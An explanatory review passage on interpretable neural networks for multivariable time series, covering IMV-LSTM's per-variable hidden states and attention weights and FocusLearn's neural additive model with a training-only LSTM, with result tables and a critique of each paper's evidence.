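In an ordinary LSTM, every unit can mix all the input variables. Guo, Lin and Antulov-Fantulin (2019), in *Exploring Interpretable LSTM Neural Networks over Multi-Variable Data*, gave each variable its own part of the hidden state. In their IMV-LSTM, the cell input for variable $n$ depends only on that variable's current value and its own earlier state:

$$j^n_t = \tanh(W^n h^n_{t-1} + U^n x^n_t + b^n)$$

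IMV-LSTM has two versions. In IMV-Tensor, each variable also has its own gates, so the network amounts to a set of parallel LSTMs and each state is guaranteed to describe only its own variable. IMV-Full does not guarantee this, because its gates read all the variables. Guo and colleagues argue that each state still belongs to a single variable because the gates only scale it, but the scaling can carry information about other variables. For example, if rain closes the input gate of the temperature state, that state depends on whether it rained as well as on how warm it was.

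Attention over time then summarizes each variable's states, and the network computes a separate forecast $\mu_n$ from each summary. The final forecast is a weighted average of these, with one attention weight per variable. For example, if the pollution forecast from wind is 50 with weight 0.7 and the forecast from pressure is 90 with weight 0.3, the final forecast is 62. During training, the network also learns a fixed importance for each variable, which combines these weights with how well each variable's forecast fits the data.

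The table shows root mean squared errors on three tasks. For the last three columns, Guo and colleagues retrained each model on only the half of the variables it had ranked highest. For the last row, they instead chose the half most strongly correlated with the target.

| Model | Air pollution | Solar power | Room temperature | Air, half | Solar, half | Room, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 25.28 | 164.10 | 0.017 | – | – | – |
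| RETAIN | 31.12 | 250.69 | 0.048 | 49.25 | 226.38 | 0.060 |
| IMV-Full | 24.47 | 157.32 | 0.015 | 24.32 | 162.14 | 0.015 |
| IMV-Tensor | 24.29 | 156.32 | 0.009 | 24.12 | 157.64 | 0.007 |
| IMV-Tensor, by correlation | – | – | – | 24.84 | 161.98 | 0.013 |

Both versions beat all the competing models, and the strict separation in IMV-Tensor did no harm. However, the competitors did not include a plain LSTM. Guo and colleagues say that IMV-Full behaves identically to one, but they did not measure this, so it is unknown how much worse, if at all, the separation makes the model perform than a plain LSTM.

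The retraining experiment is a real test of the importance scores, since retraining on the variables that IMV-Tensor ranked highest worked better than retraining on the most correlated ones on all three tasks. It shows that these variables are useful for forecasting, but not that the original network relied on them. Guo and colleagues also note that wind, rain and snow ranked high for air pollution, which agrees with research on the subject and makes the scores plausible.

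A variable can also have a high weight but little influence on the forecast. If the forecast from pressure were always 60 regardless of its readings, pressure could have a weight of 0.3 and a change in its readings would still barely affect the result. A variable can also affect the forecast by shifting weight between the other variables, as in RETAIN.

### A recurrent part that disappears after training

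FocusLearn separates the variables even more strictly. Su, Kloukinas and d'Avila Garcez (2023), in *FocusLearn*, built on neural additive models, which give each input feature its own small network and add up the outputs:

$$\text{score} = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

Each $f_i$ depends on one feature, so a curve can show that feature's exact contribution at every value. For instance, the curve for afternoon humidity showed that values above 60% count towards a prediction of rain the next day.

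During training, FocusLearn also contains an LSTM and an attention layer. The attention layer scores the features, selects the best ten, and scales the first layer of each feature's network by that feature's score. Su and colleagues then remove the LSTM and the attention layer, so the finished model predicts from the sum alone. The curves therefore explain the finished model completely, but it is no longer recurrent, since it carries no state from one step to the next. The curves don't show what the LSTM learned.

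*Explaining Time Series Data with Interpretable Modular Neural Networks* (Su, 2025) reports results on four datasets. The table gives a percentage-type error, where lower is better, for air pollution and energy, and accuracy for brain recordings (EEG) and next-day rain.

| Model | Air | Energy | EEG | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FocusLearn | 0.264 | 0.370 | 82.0% | 85.2% |
| Neural additive model | 0.522 | 1.380 | 54.3% | 81.7% |
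| LSTM | 0.294 | 1.502 | 50.0% | 84.2% |
| LSTM with attention | 0.285 | 0.353 | 39.1% | 86.2% |
| Encoder–decoder with attention | 0.255 | 0.463 | 70.5% | 86.1% |

FocusLearn clearly improves on the plain additive model, and it beats the LSTM on all four datasets. But the LSTM was a weak baseline, with accuracy no better than chance on the EEG data. The best network with attention did slightly better than FocusLearn on every dataset except EEG. On a fifth dataset, from hearing-aid users, the LSTM had a lower error than FocusLearn in the 2023 paper (0.181 against 0.211).

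Some of the other evidence is hard to interpret. For rain, the paper and the thesis report the same accuracy for FocusLearn, but the paper gives an F1 score of 0.52 and the thesis gives 0.79. Gradient-boosted trees scored 0.55, so FocusLearn was either slightly worse or much better. Su and colleagues also trained FocusLearn on all 21 weather features to show that selecting features helps, and they report that accuracy was more than twice as high with ten. The 21-feature version must therefore have scored below 43% on a question with two answers, while the plain additive model reached 82%. Training probably failed, so the comparison is poor evidence that the extra features did harm.

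The additive form cannot represent interactions between features, because each feature's contribution is the same whatever the values of the others. For example, it cannot represent a wind direction that brings rain only when the air is humid. Su and colleagues leave such interactions to future work.
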